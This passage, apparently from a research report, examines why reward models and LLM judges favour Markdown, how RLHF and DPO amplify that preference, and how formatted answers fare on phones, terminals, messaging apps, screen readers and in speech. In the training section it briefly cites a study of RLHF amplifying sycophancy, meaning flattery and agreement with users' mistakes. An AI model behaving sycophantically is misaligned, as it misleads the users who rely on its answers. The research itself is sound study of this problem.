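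Some models do better on Hard, where the right answer is the shorter or plainer one. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that Liu and colleagues used as a scorer, got 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard. They also looked at four chatbots trained with PPO against different reward models. The higher a reward model's Hard score on chat, the less its chatbot's benchmark result depended on style.

### Benchmarks that score the Markdown itself

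In these tests, formatting is a distraction from the content. Two other benchmarks measure formatting itself, but their criteria for good formatting conflict.

*MDEval*, by Chen and colleagues, measures whether a model uses Markdown without being told to. A model answers a question, and GPT-4o rewrites the answer in Markdown to make it more structured while keeping the text the same where possible. A program converts both versions to HTML and keeps only the tags, the codes that mark a heading, a paragraph or a list item. The score depends on how many changes would turn one sequence of tags into the other:

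score = 1 − (changes needed) / (length of the longer sequence)

Suppose the original answer is two plain paragraphs, and GPT-4o turns it into a heading, a paragraph and a list of three items. If each tag counts as one unit, the original has two tags and the new version has six. Getting from one to the other takes five changes (one paragraph becomes a heading, and the list and its three items are new), so the score is 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17. An answer that GPT-4o would leave unchanged scores 1. DeepSeek-V2 Chat came first among nine models with 0.946, ahead of GPT-4o itself at 0.865. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.569, although it was stronger than several models that scored higher.

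Good Markdown here means roughly the amount that GPT-4o would add when someone asks it for more structure. Chen and colleagues also filtered out questions that tend to get short answers, for which Markdown is unnecessary. The benchmark is therefore much better at detecting too little formatting than too much, and it has no cases where the best answer is a plain sentence. They describe its setting as the web chatbot. Converting answers to HTML is better than reading the raw string in one way, because bold text that fails to parse leaves no tag. But a table that fits on a wide monitor and runs off a phone screen has the same tags on both.

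In *FMBench* (Wang, Zhou and Ding, 2026), by contrast, the user specifies the layout. The model receives a document and a description of the sections, lists, tables and quotations it should have, and must reformat the document to match without changing the content or its order. A model that adds an attractive table nobody asked for has made a mistake, though *MDEval* might have rewarded it.

*FMBench* scores structure in a way that makes such mistakes hard to catch. A language model summarises the output and a reference document, and a second program compares the meanings of the two summaries. A summary of a document with a broken table may read just like a summary of one with a working table. The four models tested scored between 0.954 and 0.971 out of 1 for structure before any training on the task, and between 0.960 and 0.971 after the full training, so either they were nearly perfect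 from the start or the measure misses their mistakes.

Wang and colleagues chose Markdown partly because they think software can render it consistently across clients, but they acknowledge that their benchmark can't cover every renderer's behaviour and may miss faults in table alignment or white space. A missing space before a 6 is one such fault.

### Raw source or training data

There is stronger evidence that the gap between judges and people comes from what the judges learned in training than from the difference in display, where people see bold text and judges get asterisks.

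All seven models in the test by Zhang and colleagues received the same strings, yet their win rates for emojis ran from 15% to 97.25%. Reading raw source can't explain these differences, because they all read it. Two of the models differ only in their training, since OffsetBias is FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several other biases. That training lowered the preference for bold text from 95.5% to 77.5% and raised the preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%.

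Training data also favor structured answers, which could teach reward models to prefer them. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data of the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, structured answers won 65.5% of the time against unstructured ones. Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model can learn to strongly favor bold text or lists even when biased pairs make up less than 1% of its training data.

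A judge's instructions also affect its format preferences. GPT-4 labelled both AlpacaEval and another dataset, UltraFeedback, from text. The format preferences were weaker in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately before a winner was determined. The two datasets contain different answers, so the comparison is only suggestive. Soumik kept the answers fixed and asked the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for Markdown fell from +0.68 to +0.49, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from +0.76 to +0.60.

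The direction of the gap is another clue. A person reading raw source would probably find the marks a nuisance and like Markdown less than someone who saw the page rendered, but the judges in Soumik's test favored it more. They seem to associate the marks with answers that usually win, regardless of how the marks appear in the input.

The display still matters, because many of the winning labels came from people looking at rendered pages. Reading raw source causes a separate problem when the rendered result depends on something the markup doesn't make obvious, such as a table's width on a phone or how a renderer handles a missing space. Retraining a judge on better labels could correct its general preference for tables, but it might still have no way to tell whether a particular table fits the screen.

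*MDEval* provides limited evidence on whether processing Markdown before judging helps. When GPT-4o scored an answer's Markdown directly from the text, it ranked pairs of answers the same way people did in 73.8% of cases, compared with 84.1% for the method that converts the Markdown to HTML. But a simple rule that counted Markdown elements and discouraged excess reached 83.4%. Most of the improvement seems to come from counting the formatting explicitly, which doesn't require a rendered page.

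### A judge with a screenshot

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a judge that accepts both text and images. They could give it the same pairs of answers twice, once as raw source and once as screenshots of the rendered page. The judge's training would be the same both times, so any change in its preference for formatting would have to come from the input. No published study appears to have done this.

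The closest related study, *MUDDLE* (2026), tests models' understanding rather than their judgment. It gives them the same documents as Markdown, as images of pages and as PDF files. Full-size images exceeded the model providers' limits, so the researchers shrank and compressed them, and they treat the resulting differences in resolution as a known confound. A judge might similarly mark down a rendered table because the text in its screenshot was too small to read.

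A third version of each answer would deal with most of this. It would be a screenshot of the raw source, with the asterisks visible and the type the same size as on the rendered page. Any change in the judge's preferences between the text and the screenshot of that text would be due to the switch to images, and any change between the two screenshots would be due to the rendering. Showing the judge the same answers at the width of a phone would then test whether it stops rewarding a table once half of it is off the screen.

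## How training turns a display preference into a habit

A reward model that scores Markdown higher affects users only once a developer uses it to train a chatbot. Even if raters only mildly preferred Markdown, training can then lead the chatbot to use it in almost every answer, including those read on displays that show the raw symbols.

### When formatting is the wrong default

Take a formatted answer and a plain one with the same content, and count the plain one as worth 0. Let the formatted one be worth +a to readers whose display renders it and −b to readers whose display doesn't, on the scale of the Bradley–Terry scores. If a share p of users have rendering, a chatbot that always formats gives its users an average value of

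pa − (1 − p)b

This is negative when p is below b / (a + b), and users would then be better off with a chatbot that never formatted. The threshold depends only on the ratio of b to a. It is one half if raw marks do as much harm as rendered formatting does good, and one fifth if they do a quarter as much.

If all raters see rendered pages, the reward model learns a score gap of +a. Their votes contain no information about b or p, so the gap is the same whether 95% or 5% of users see rendered pages.

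Suppose that a = 0.4 and b = 0.8. These numbers are invented, since nobody appears to have measured b. Formatted answers then win about 60% of votes on a rendered page, and the threshold is 0.8 / 1.2, or two thirds. If only half of users have rendering, the possible policies compare like this:

| Policy | Value with rendering | Value without rendering | Average at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always format | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
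| Never format | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format only where rendered | +0.4 | 0 | +0.2 |

A surface-aware chatbot does best for any p between 0 and 1, because it gets the benefit without the harm.

The calculation assumes that formatting has one fixed value on each kind of display, although a table of cooking times and a table of jokes clearly differ in usefulness. It assumes that raters and users whose displays render formatting have the same tastes. It also assumes that values can be compared across users, so that a loss of 0.8 for someone at a terminal outweighs a gain of 0.4 for someone on a web page. Votes can't establish the last assumption, because a Bradley–Terry gap measures how consistently people choose one answer, and people who find asterisks only slightly annoying might still pick the plain version nearly every time.

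*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for averaging rewards when a single model has to serve several types of user. It shows that, under mild conditions, the only consistent way to combine the users' rewards is a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant. Equal weight for every user is the natural choice.

### Why pooled votes can miss the average

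A developer can fail to learn this average even with unlimited votes from raters who have the same mix of displays as the users.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' votes but doesn't reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity. The display also fits this definition, though they don't discuss it. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by how often each one beats the alternatives. This rule, known as the Borda count, can give a different order from ranking by average value.

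For example, suppose that 80% of raters see rendered answers and mildly prefer formatting (a = 0.5), while 20% see raw source and strongly dislike it (b = 3). The average value of formatting is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3, or −0.2. But a strong dislike can remove only the votes of the raters who have it. The formatted answer wins 62% of votes in the large group and 5% in the small one, or 50.7% overall, so the reward model scores it slightly above the plain answer.

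Shirali and colleagues show that no method can recover the average from anonymous votes. The data must include some information about who voted or, in this case, which display they used.

### From a 60% preference to a 98% habit

The penalty for drifting from the starting model is usually β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this stage. The best possible trade-off between reward and penalty has a known solution:

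new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

For a formatted and a plain answer whose rewards differ by a, this means that

new odds of formatting = old odds × exp(a / β)

With a = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(4), or about 55. A chatbot that formatted half its answers before training would format about 98% of them afterward. With β = 1 it would format 60%, which matches the share of raters' votes that went to formatted answers, and a smaller β exaggerates the raters' preference.

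In the example where half of users see formatting rendered, the reward model's average score would rise from 0.20 to 0.39 as the share of formatted answers grew from 50% to 98%, while the average value to users would fall from −0.10 to about −0.20. The training scores would not reveal this decline. If the reward model had instead learned the true average value of formatting an answer, −0.2, the same formula would reduce the share of formatted answers to about 12%.

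DPO has the same optimum. Its loss scores each answer as β × log(new probability / reference probability). If 60% of the labels favour the formatted version, the loss is lowest when that version scores 0.4 higher than the plain one, which again requires multiplying the odds of the formatted version over the plain one by exp(0.4 / β).

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce chatbots that use formatting at very different rates.

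The effect of training also depends on how often the chatbot already formats its replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training amplifies flattery and agreement with users' mistakes, but their results hold for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. The change in how often a feature appears shrinks towards zero as its starting share approaches 0 or 1. With the multiplier of 55, a chatbot that formats 1% of its replies to some prompt would format about 36% after training, but one that formats 1 in 10,000 would format only about 1 in 180.

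Real answers also differ in content, so the difference in their rewards isn't constant. Shapira and colleagues show that, under weak optimisation, a feature becomes more common if answers that have it score higher on average than answers that lack it. The feature doesn't have to cause the higher scores. If a chatbot uses lists mainly in answers with more content, training that rewards the extra content will also produce more lists.

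*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) is the closest published analysis of this chain of effects. It traces how raters' states shift their judgments and how that shift passes through the reward model to the chatbot. Independent errors tend to cancel out over many votes, but a consistent shift remains and changes the odds that one answer is preferred over another. According to the paper, the size of this effect in real systems has not been measured, and the same is true of the effect of displays.

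### Adding a preference for bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues tested part of this chain by adding a formatting preference to training data. From a set of UltraFeedback pairs, they deleted the examples that contained the pattern they were studying, then added a few pairs in which an answer with the pattern beat the same answer without it. They trained each reward model from Llama 3 8B Instruct and tested it on the matched pairs they had used for existing judges.

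| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chose bold, after adding bold pairs | Chose lists, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is no more than about 500 pairs. Roughly 100 were enough to raise the list figure by 20 points.

Two features of the design make the reward model unusually easy to sway. The answers in each added pair differ only in the pattern, so the pattern is the only thing the reward model can learn to prefer from them. Examples of the pattern had also been removed from the rest of the data, so few or no other pairs could offset the added ones. In ordinary preference data, formatted answers win and lose for many reasons, so 500 biased pairs would probably have less effect.

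### What DPO, PPO and best-of-n did to the answers

Zhang and colleagues then used these reward models to train chatbots. In the first DPO experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model ranked them, and the researchers trained Llama on the best and worst of the five. They ran the experiment with four reward models: the baseline, one trained with added bold pairs, one with added list pairs, and one with both.

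All four chatbots used more bold text and more lists than the starting model. The reward model with added bold pairs increased bold text more than the baseline did, and the one with both kinds of pairs increased both bold text and lists more than the baseline did. Since the prompts and the starting model were the same, the added pairs probably caused the extra formatting.

The baseline reward model had chosen the list version in only 51% of matched pairs, yet training against it still increased lists, so this result needs a different explanation. Based on the averaging condition that Shapira and colleagues derived, Llama's answers with lists may have scored higher because they were longer or more complete. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting formatted examples from a reward model's data isn't enough to prevent the increase. An increase in formatting also doesn't prove that the reward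 model favours formatting for its own sake.

The comparison of training methods switched to a version of Llama 3 8B that was trained only on demonstrations and rarely used bold text. It used the reward model with both kinds of added pairs. The table also includes two models that other groups, RLHFlow and OpenRLHF, trained from the same starting point without these pairs.

| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
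|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 26.96% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| RLHFlow, iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.74% |
| OpenRLHF, PPO | 7.85% | 57.44% |

Offline DPO collects all its answers before training starts. Iterative DPO collected them in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, using the current chatbot to generate new answers each time. After one round, it used about as much formatting as offline DPO did after all 60,000 prompts. The later rounds had more formatted answers to choose from. The researchers also reset the reference model each round, so the penalty applied only to drift within that round. In the idealised formula, three complete rounds would multiply the odds by exp(3a / β) instead of exp(a / β).

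None of these models came close to formatting everything, even though PPO started with a KL coefficient of only 0.01. With that coefficient and a score gap of 0.4, the optimal model would format essentially every answer. PPO made only one pass over its data, and real rewards also depend on content, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of training than to where it will stop.

The models trained by RLHFlow and OpenRLHF are evidence that bold text can increase without a deliberate bias. Their reward models learned from larger collections of preference data, and bold text still rose from under 0.4% to 41.5% in one case and 7.85% in the other.

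The chatbots also improved on AlpacaEval, where the iterative DPO model's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.2% to 33.06%. Its score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, rose only from 30.0% to 30.7%. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may come from presentation, since the judge, GPT-4, tends to choose formatted answers, though real improvements in helpfulness would not show up in MATH scores either.

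Best-of-n had a smaller effect. When the doubly biased reward model chose among n answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the share with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. If bold text had appeared at random and the reward model had always chosen an answer with bold text when there was one, choosing between just two answers would have raised the share to 67%. Evidently, either the reward model often chose on content, or Llama's answers to a prompt often all had the same format.

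The experiments show that a formatting preference in the labels can reach a chatbot's answers, wherever the preference came from. They didn't test the effect of display, because GPT-4 had labelled the original pairs from text and the added pairs followed a fixed rule. To test it, researchers could train one chatbot on votes from raters who saw rendered pages and another on votes from raters who saw the raw source, then compare how often the chatbots use formatting.

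### Other sources of heavy formatting

A chatbot can learn to write in headings and bullets from pretraining as well as from preference training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, including a lot of Markdown from sites such as GitHub. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no training as an assistant, write on ten everyday topics. The ten samples contained 28 Markdown features in total. That is one small model and few samples, but it shows that the habit can begin before raters judge any answers.

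Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that later training doesn't make the style more extreme. The study compared four base models with their assistant versions on 24 features, including headings, lists, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and found no statistically significant difference in any pair. But the test is weak, because even a rise in one pair from 8 to 105 times the frequency in ordinary text, averaged across features, wasn't significant. Headings account for most of that average, so a test across all 24 features could easily miss a large change in Markdown.

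Mahapatra's explanation for the base models is more persuasive. People mostly ask chatbots for explanations, and explanatory documents have more headings and lists than text in general. A model could therefore format heavily just by imitating the kind of document that fits the request.

Demonstrations can create habits as well. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced odd behaviour in Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to accidental patterns in its example answers. In one mathematics dataset, many questions contained LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and many answers used a Python package called SymPy. Adding LaTeX to other questions, without changing their meaning, made Tülu 3 use SymPy 50% more often. The habit survived reinforcement learning on mathematics. The researchers also studied a habit of rejecting true statements, and confirmed that the suspect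 examples caused it by retraining models with more or fewer of them. They didn't test Markdown, but demonstrations that put headings in every piece of advice could plausibly create a formatting habit in the same way.

Before preference training, the starting model in the DPO and PPO comparison already used lists in 27% of its answers, so pretraining and demonstrations were enough to produce a substantial list habit. Bold text was almost absent until preference training began.

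Length is harder to rule out as a cause, because longer answers have more room for formatting, but it probably doesn't explain all of reward models' preference for formatting. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, preference models chose the wordier version only 60.1% of the time, far less often than they chose the structured version. A chatbot could still learn to write more lists because it learned to write longer answers.

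Penalising length during training wouldn't solve the problem without side effects. When Lamparth and colleagues did this with a small Llama model, its answers became shorter but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Penalising length had changed other features of the answers, and it might change formatting too.

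Some models may have copied their formatting from other chatbots. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Markdown helps to tell assistant models apart, and that models can inherit many such quirks from synthetic training data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training open models on the output of closed ones as common practice. A developer can thus pass on the preferences of another company's raters, including any effects of how answers were displayed to them, without ever hiring raters. This makes it difficult to tell from the finished model whether its formatting came from imitation or display preferences.

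Developers also train formatting on purpose. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a round of DPO that the Ling team added, in which the preferred and rejected answers had the same reasoning but different formatting. The team wanted the model to follow formatting instructions more reliably, and the added training reduced the penalties for formatting errors.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't show how much each cause contributes to heavy formatting. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues remain the clearest evidence that preference training can greatly increase formatting, while the studies of base models and demonstrations show that this training often strengthens an existing tendency.

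Under the KL formula, a chatbot's behavior after the reward is corrected still depends on its starting habit. Suppose demonstrations have left a chatbot formatting 90% of its answers, and its developer replaces the raters' reward of +0.4 for formatting with the correct average of −0.2. With β = 0.1, the best trade-off still formats about 55% of answers, because the penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting habit.

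## How formatted answers appear on phones, in terminals and in messaging apps

A formatting preference learned from rendered desktop pages does harm only if enough people read answers on other displays. Many people use chatbots on phones, but a phone app can render Markdown well, so we can't tell from usage figures how many readers see raw Markdown symbols or unreadable tables.

### How many people use chatbots on phones

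The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that around 110 million people in the US used chatbots only through mobile apps in 2025, up from 13 million at the start of 2024, according to *AI on Mobile Skyrockets*, a summary of the firm's yearly report. That was more than half of US chatbot users. Another 34 million used both apps and the mobile web.

Mobile devices accounted for 30.0% of ChatGPT's traffic, 30.6% of Gemini's and 31.1% of Copilot's, according to figures from the analytics firm Similarweb reported in AIgazine's *Desktop vs mobile*. These figures appear to cover visits to the services' websites, which would leave out people who use only the app. Most of a chatbot's users could therefore be on phones even if most of its web visits come from desktops.

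OpenAI's user totals don't show what share of ChatGPT users are on mobile. TechRound reported that the company counted more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, across web and mobile combined. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* cites a Sensor Tower estimate of over a billion monthly mobile users in May. Dividing one number by the other wouldn't give the mobile share, because one is weekly and the other is monthly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) breaks usage down by region, language and depth of use, but not by device.

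None of these figures covers terminals, messaging apps or programs that call a model through an API. They also don't measure p, the share of users whose displays render formatting. A phone app user may count towards p when the answer has bold text, but be no better off than a terminal user when it has a six-column table.

People also ask different questions on different devices. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, excluding business accounts. On phones, health and fitness was the most common topic at every hour of the day. On desktops, work and career came first between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. The researchers suggested that a desktop agent should aim for "information density" while a mobile one might favor "brevity", as quoted in Axios' *Microsoft Copilot is getting personal* (2025). They based this on conversation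 topics and did not test layouts. The difference in topics would complicate any comparison of phone and desktop votes in an arena.

### Wide tables and nested lists

Wide tables are hard to use on a phone. If the screen fits 40 characters on a line, five equal columns get at most eight characters each, and a cell with an 80-character sentence takes at least ten lines. The app can instead let the table scroll sideways, which keeps the rows short, but then readers can't see the first and fifth columns together to compare them.

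Nested lists lose space more gradually. If each level moves the text four characters to the right, an item at the third level has 28 of the 40 characters left. On a desktop page with 100 characters per line, it would have 88.

These widths are only examples, and other formatting may help more on a phone than on a desktop. A long paragraph can fill a phone screen, so a heading or short bullet gives the reader somewhere to stop. We can't calculate from line widths how much a bad layout slows people down or how many mistakes it causes. Researchers could measure the slowdown by timing people as they look up the same fact in a table and in a list, both at phone width.

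### Plain text and terminals

Text messages, plain-text emails and many web forms don't convert Markdown at all. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to draft a complaint, copies the raw source and pastes it into a shop's contact form. The shop's employee sees this:

```
**Order number:** 4471
**Problem:** The egg timer doesn't ring.
```

When a customer has a chatbot draft a complaint, the draft looks fine on the chatbot's page, so neither the customer nor a rater looking at a similar page has a reason to object. If the complaint then arrives with visible asterisks, the recipient, who never used the chatbot, may take them as a sign that the customer didn't write it.

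A single emoji cuts the number of characters that fit in one SMS from 160 to 70, so the phone has to split a long answer into more parts.

Some terminal programs show an answer's raw source, and others render part of it. They can usually print bold or colored text, but they can't print a heading in larger type. Table rows wider than the window wrap. In a window 80 characters wide, the last 15 characters of each 95-character row move to the next line and appear under the first column.

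Partial renderers can also have bugs. Lee and Kang collected bug reports from developers' tools, including one about Gemini CLI, Google's terminal chatbot, failing to render code blocks properly. Such reports show that a failure happens, but not how often.

### Slack, Telegram, Signal and WhatsApp

Messaging apps differ in which marks they accept, and one app can treat the same string in two ways.

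In mrkdwn, Slack's default syntax, single asterisks make text bold and underscores make it italic, according to Slack's *Formatting message text*. Markdown uses single asterisks for italics, so a word italicized that way appears bold in Slack. Apps that post in mrkdwn have no list syntax, and Slack suggests typing hyphens and line breaks instead. Markdown lists already look like that in raw form, so they lose little formatting, but tables lose much more. According to *How to render tables in Slack markdown*, a guide from the notification software company Knock, a Markdown table sent as mrkdwn appears as literal vertical bars and dashes.

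Slack also offers a separate field for standard Markdown, which it recommends for answers from language models because they can "get lost in translation". An earlier version of Slack's *Markdown block* documentation listed tables as unsupported and said headings of every level appeared as plain bold text. On March 6, 2026, Slack's *New supported markdown types for rich text in Block Kit* (2026) announced support for tables, task lists, dividers and headings of different sizes. The egg answer can therefore appear in Slack with a proper table or with rows of vertical bars, depending on which field the developer used. Phone notifications use a third field, the message's plain text, regardless of what the formatted version contains.

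Telegram expanded its formatting at about the same time. For ordinary bot messages, grammY's *ParseMode*, the documentation of a library for building bots, lists bold and italic text, links, quotations and code, but not headings, lists or tables. In June 2026 Telegram added rich messages, which can have all three, as well as formulas and up to 32,768 characters, according to Fla's *Telegram now supports rich formatting for chatbots*. Telegram's official bot documentation lists changes to rich messages in two later versions. Telegram also gave ordinary users headings, tables and lists, according to its *Rich Text Editor, Communities, Ephemeral Messages in Groups, 350 Million GIFs*.

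Developers still have to make their bots send the new kind of message. Vercel's *Chat SDK now supports rich text in Telegram* announced that bots built with its tools would show real headings and tables "instead of flattened text". Bots whose developers haven't made such a change may keep sending ordinary messages.

Signal instead takes text without formatting marks and a separate list of the positions to format, as OpenClaw's *Markdown formatting* explains. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can use through messaging apps, converts its answers for each app. For "Hello world - see docs.", the list it sends to Signal specifies bold from position 6 to 11, which covers the word "world". The link on "docs" becomes an address in parentheses. OpenClaw groups WhatsApp with the apps that take plain text or have their own formatting rules. By default, it rewrites tables as bullets for both WhatsApp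 and Signal.

| Where the answer goes | Bold | Headings | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack, default text | Single asterisks | Not listed | Bars and dashes stay visible |
| Slack, Markdown field | Double asterisks | Different sizes since March 2026 | Since March 2026 |
| Telegram, ordinary bot message | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Telegram, rich message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signal, through OpenClaw | Positions sent with the text | Not listed | Rewritten as bullets |

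Documentation is good evidence of what an app displays, but not of how much the display bothers readers. It also goes out of date quickly. Telling a model never to use tables in Slack or Telegram was sensible in January 2026, but by July it was wrong for both apps' newer message types.

### Screen readers

A screen reader turns the contents of a display into speech or braille. On a rendered web page, headings and tables are HTML elements, so a blind reader can jump from one heading to the next or move through a table cell by cell and hear the column names. If the page shows raw Markdown, the headings are only lines of text that begin with hash signs, and the reader can't jump between them.

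Rendered headings may be more useful to blind readers than to sighted ones, but bold text may be less useful to them because many screen readers don't announce it by default. Bold was the strongest formatting feature in the French arena votes, so a reward model trained on such votes could reward the formatting that helps blind readers least.

Changes that help sighted readers can make a table harder to follow with a screen reader. For most apps, OpenClaw turns tables into code blocks by default, which keeps the columns lined up on the screen. But a code block has no cells or column names, so a screen reader can only read it line by line. Converting each row into bullets avoids this problem if every bullet repeats the column names.

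All of this follows from how screen readers handle HTML. Testing is needed to show how much time or understanding blind readers gain from a well-marked answer, and sighted raters' votes are poor evidence of that.

### Broken code blocks

Lee and Kang measured one formatting failure directly. In Markdown, a line of three backticks, called a fence, opens a code block, and another closes it. Trouble starts when a model puts a whole Markdown document inside a code block and the document has a code block of its own:

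````
```markdown
# Egg timer

```python
sleep(360)
```

Then peel the eggs.
```
````

The first and last fences were supposed to enclose everything. In CommonMark, a fence followed by a word can't close a block, so the "python" line becomes ordinary text inside the outer block. The bare fence after the `sleep` command then closes the outer block. The instruction to peel the eggs falls outside it, and the last fence opens a new, empty block. Four backticks in each outer fence would have prevented this, because a shorter fence can't close a longer one.

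Nine models produced about 37,600 outputs from the 4,179 prompts in Lee and Kang's benchmark, *LatentMD*. The main part of the test had 19,128 outputs, excluding those that hit the length limit. In 38.0% of these, the content passed simple checks, such as having two headings and a code block in the right language, but the boundaries of a code block were broken. With an added check that the output addressed the task, the figure was 33.1%.

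The researchers then passed the same outputs through four renderers and three programs that extract code. Another program compared each result with the structure the output was evidently meant to have.

| Type of output | Rendered wrongly, across four renderers | Code extracted wrongly, syntax-tree method | Same, pattern matching | Same, splitting at fences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boundary error, simple document | 0.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
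| Inner fence as long as the outer one | 94.0–94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Block closed too early | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Block never closed | 67.0–67.2% | 84.0% | 100% | 99.9% |

The egg timer is an example of the error in the second row, which was the most common kind. The four renderers gave almost identical results even though three of them are meant to be more lenient, so the fault is mostly in the string, not the renderer. Chat apps may still differ. Lee and Kang describe a tutorial that looked right in a major chat assistant but lost its structure when the user copied it into a stricter editor.

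A page can render incorrectly and still look fine. In response to a real user's request for a slide presentation, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a file whose outer code block ended partway through the second slide. The rest rendered as normal headings and bullets, so the page still looked like a plausible presentation, but anyone who saved only the first code block would have lost about half of the slides. A terminal that shows raw source would have displayed the whole file, fences included, so in this case the file would have been easier to recover from the unrendered answer.

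The 38.0% figure doesn't estimate how often users encounter this problem, because a third of the main prompts were a deliberate stress test that told the model to put its entire answer in a code block. Of those outputs, 95.5% had broken boundaries. With no instruction about wrapping, 36.9% of outputs still had correct content but broken boundaries. However, those prompts also asked for Markdown documents containing code, and many asked the model to show the raw source of its examples, which people rarely request.

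For a more realistic estimate, Lee and Kang searched 1.84 million public conversations and selected 248 requests for Markdown documents likely to contain code. Across 16 models, including newer ones, 1.97% of the outputs had broken boundaries. The rate was 17.5% when a model wrapped its whole answer in a code block and 0.77% when it didn't. The rate across all chatbot use is probably well below 1.97%, since most conversations don't involve such documents.

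Newer models rarely wrap their answers unless told to, but most still do it incorrectly when told. On the main prompts without a wrapping instruction, seven newer models wrapped between 0% and 6.4% of their answers, down from 36.9% for the original nine. When told to wrap, six of the seven failed at least 96% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 failed 34.7% of the time, but it did well mainly when the inner fence had three backticks. When the prompt asked for an inner fence of four backticks, it chose a long enough outer fence only 6.2% of the time.

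### HTML instead of Markdown

In May 2026 Thariq Shihipar, an engineering lead on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, argued in *Using Claude Code* that agents should often write HTML files instead of Markdown. Agents' plans and reports had become long, and Shihipar tended not to read a Markdown file past about a hundred lines. An HTML file can have colors, diagrams, tabs and working buttons, and its layout can adapt to a phone. It opens in any browser, while most browsers don't render Markdown files. A companion page, *The unreasonable effectiveness of HTML*, has twenty example files for tasks such as planning and code review.

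The argument relies on what Shihipar and some colleagues found easier to read. The examples show what HTML can do but don't measure how much it improves readers' understanding. Shihipar also concedes that HTML uses more tokens, can take two to four times as long to generate, and makes changes between versions of a file harder to review.

The extra tokens HTML uses matter less than they once did. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Using Claude Code*, wrote that he had been asking for Markdown since the days when GPT-4 could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time and HTML's tags used too many of them. Shihipar's article made him reconsider, especially for explanations that would benefit from diagrams or interactive parts.

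Other developers objected in a Hacker News discussion of *Using Claude Code*. Some pointed out that HTML is harder to edit by hand or comment on precisely, and that it doesn't display well in Neovim, a text editor that runs in the terminal. One argued that if agents' documents are too long to read, a more readable format solves the wrong problem. InfoQ's *HTML Increasingly Better Than Markdown at Keeping Humans Engaged in Agentic Loops* also mentions critics' worries about security, since an HTML file, unlike plain text, can run code in the browser.

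The choice of display matters more with HTML, which can be much better than Markdown in a browser and much worse where nothing renders it. Unrendered, the egg answer's heading would appear as `<h2>Boiling eggs</h2>`, and every cell of the table would be wrapped in its own pair of tags. Shihipar's use avoids most of this risk because the user asks for a file and then opens it in a browser. If a chatbot wrote HTML by default, there would be no guarantee that the reader's display would render it.

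As a compromise, one commenter suggested that a model write its text in Markdown, which allows embedded HTML, and use HTML only for something like a diagram. The text would stay readable in a terminal, and only the diagram would depend on the renderer.

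## When answers are heard instead of read

Someone reading the egg answer in a terminal can ignore the hash signs and go straight to the row for hard yolks. A listener has to follow at the speaker's pace and can't skip ahead or glance back. This makes speech the clearest case of a mismatch between where people rate answers and where others use them. The mismatch affects length as well as formatting, since a 180-word answer takes 72 seconds to hear at 150 words a minute.

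Most formatting has no direct spoken form. A speaker can replace bullets with "first" and "second" and turn a parenthesis into a separate sentence, but tables are harder. The egg answer's two cooking times fit in one sentence. For a table with five columns and ten rows, a listener would need to hear a column name with almost every one of the fifty cells.

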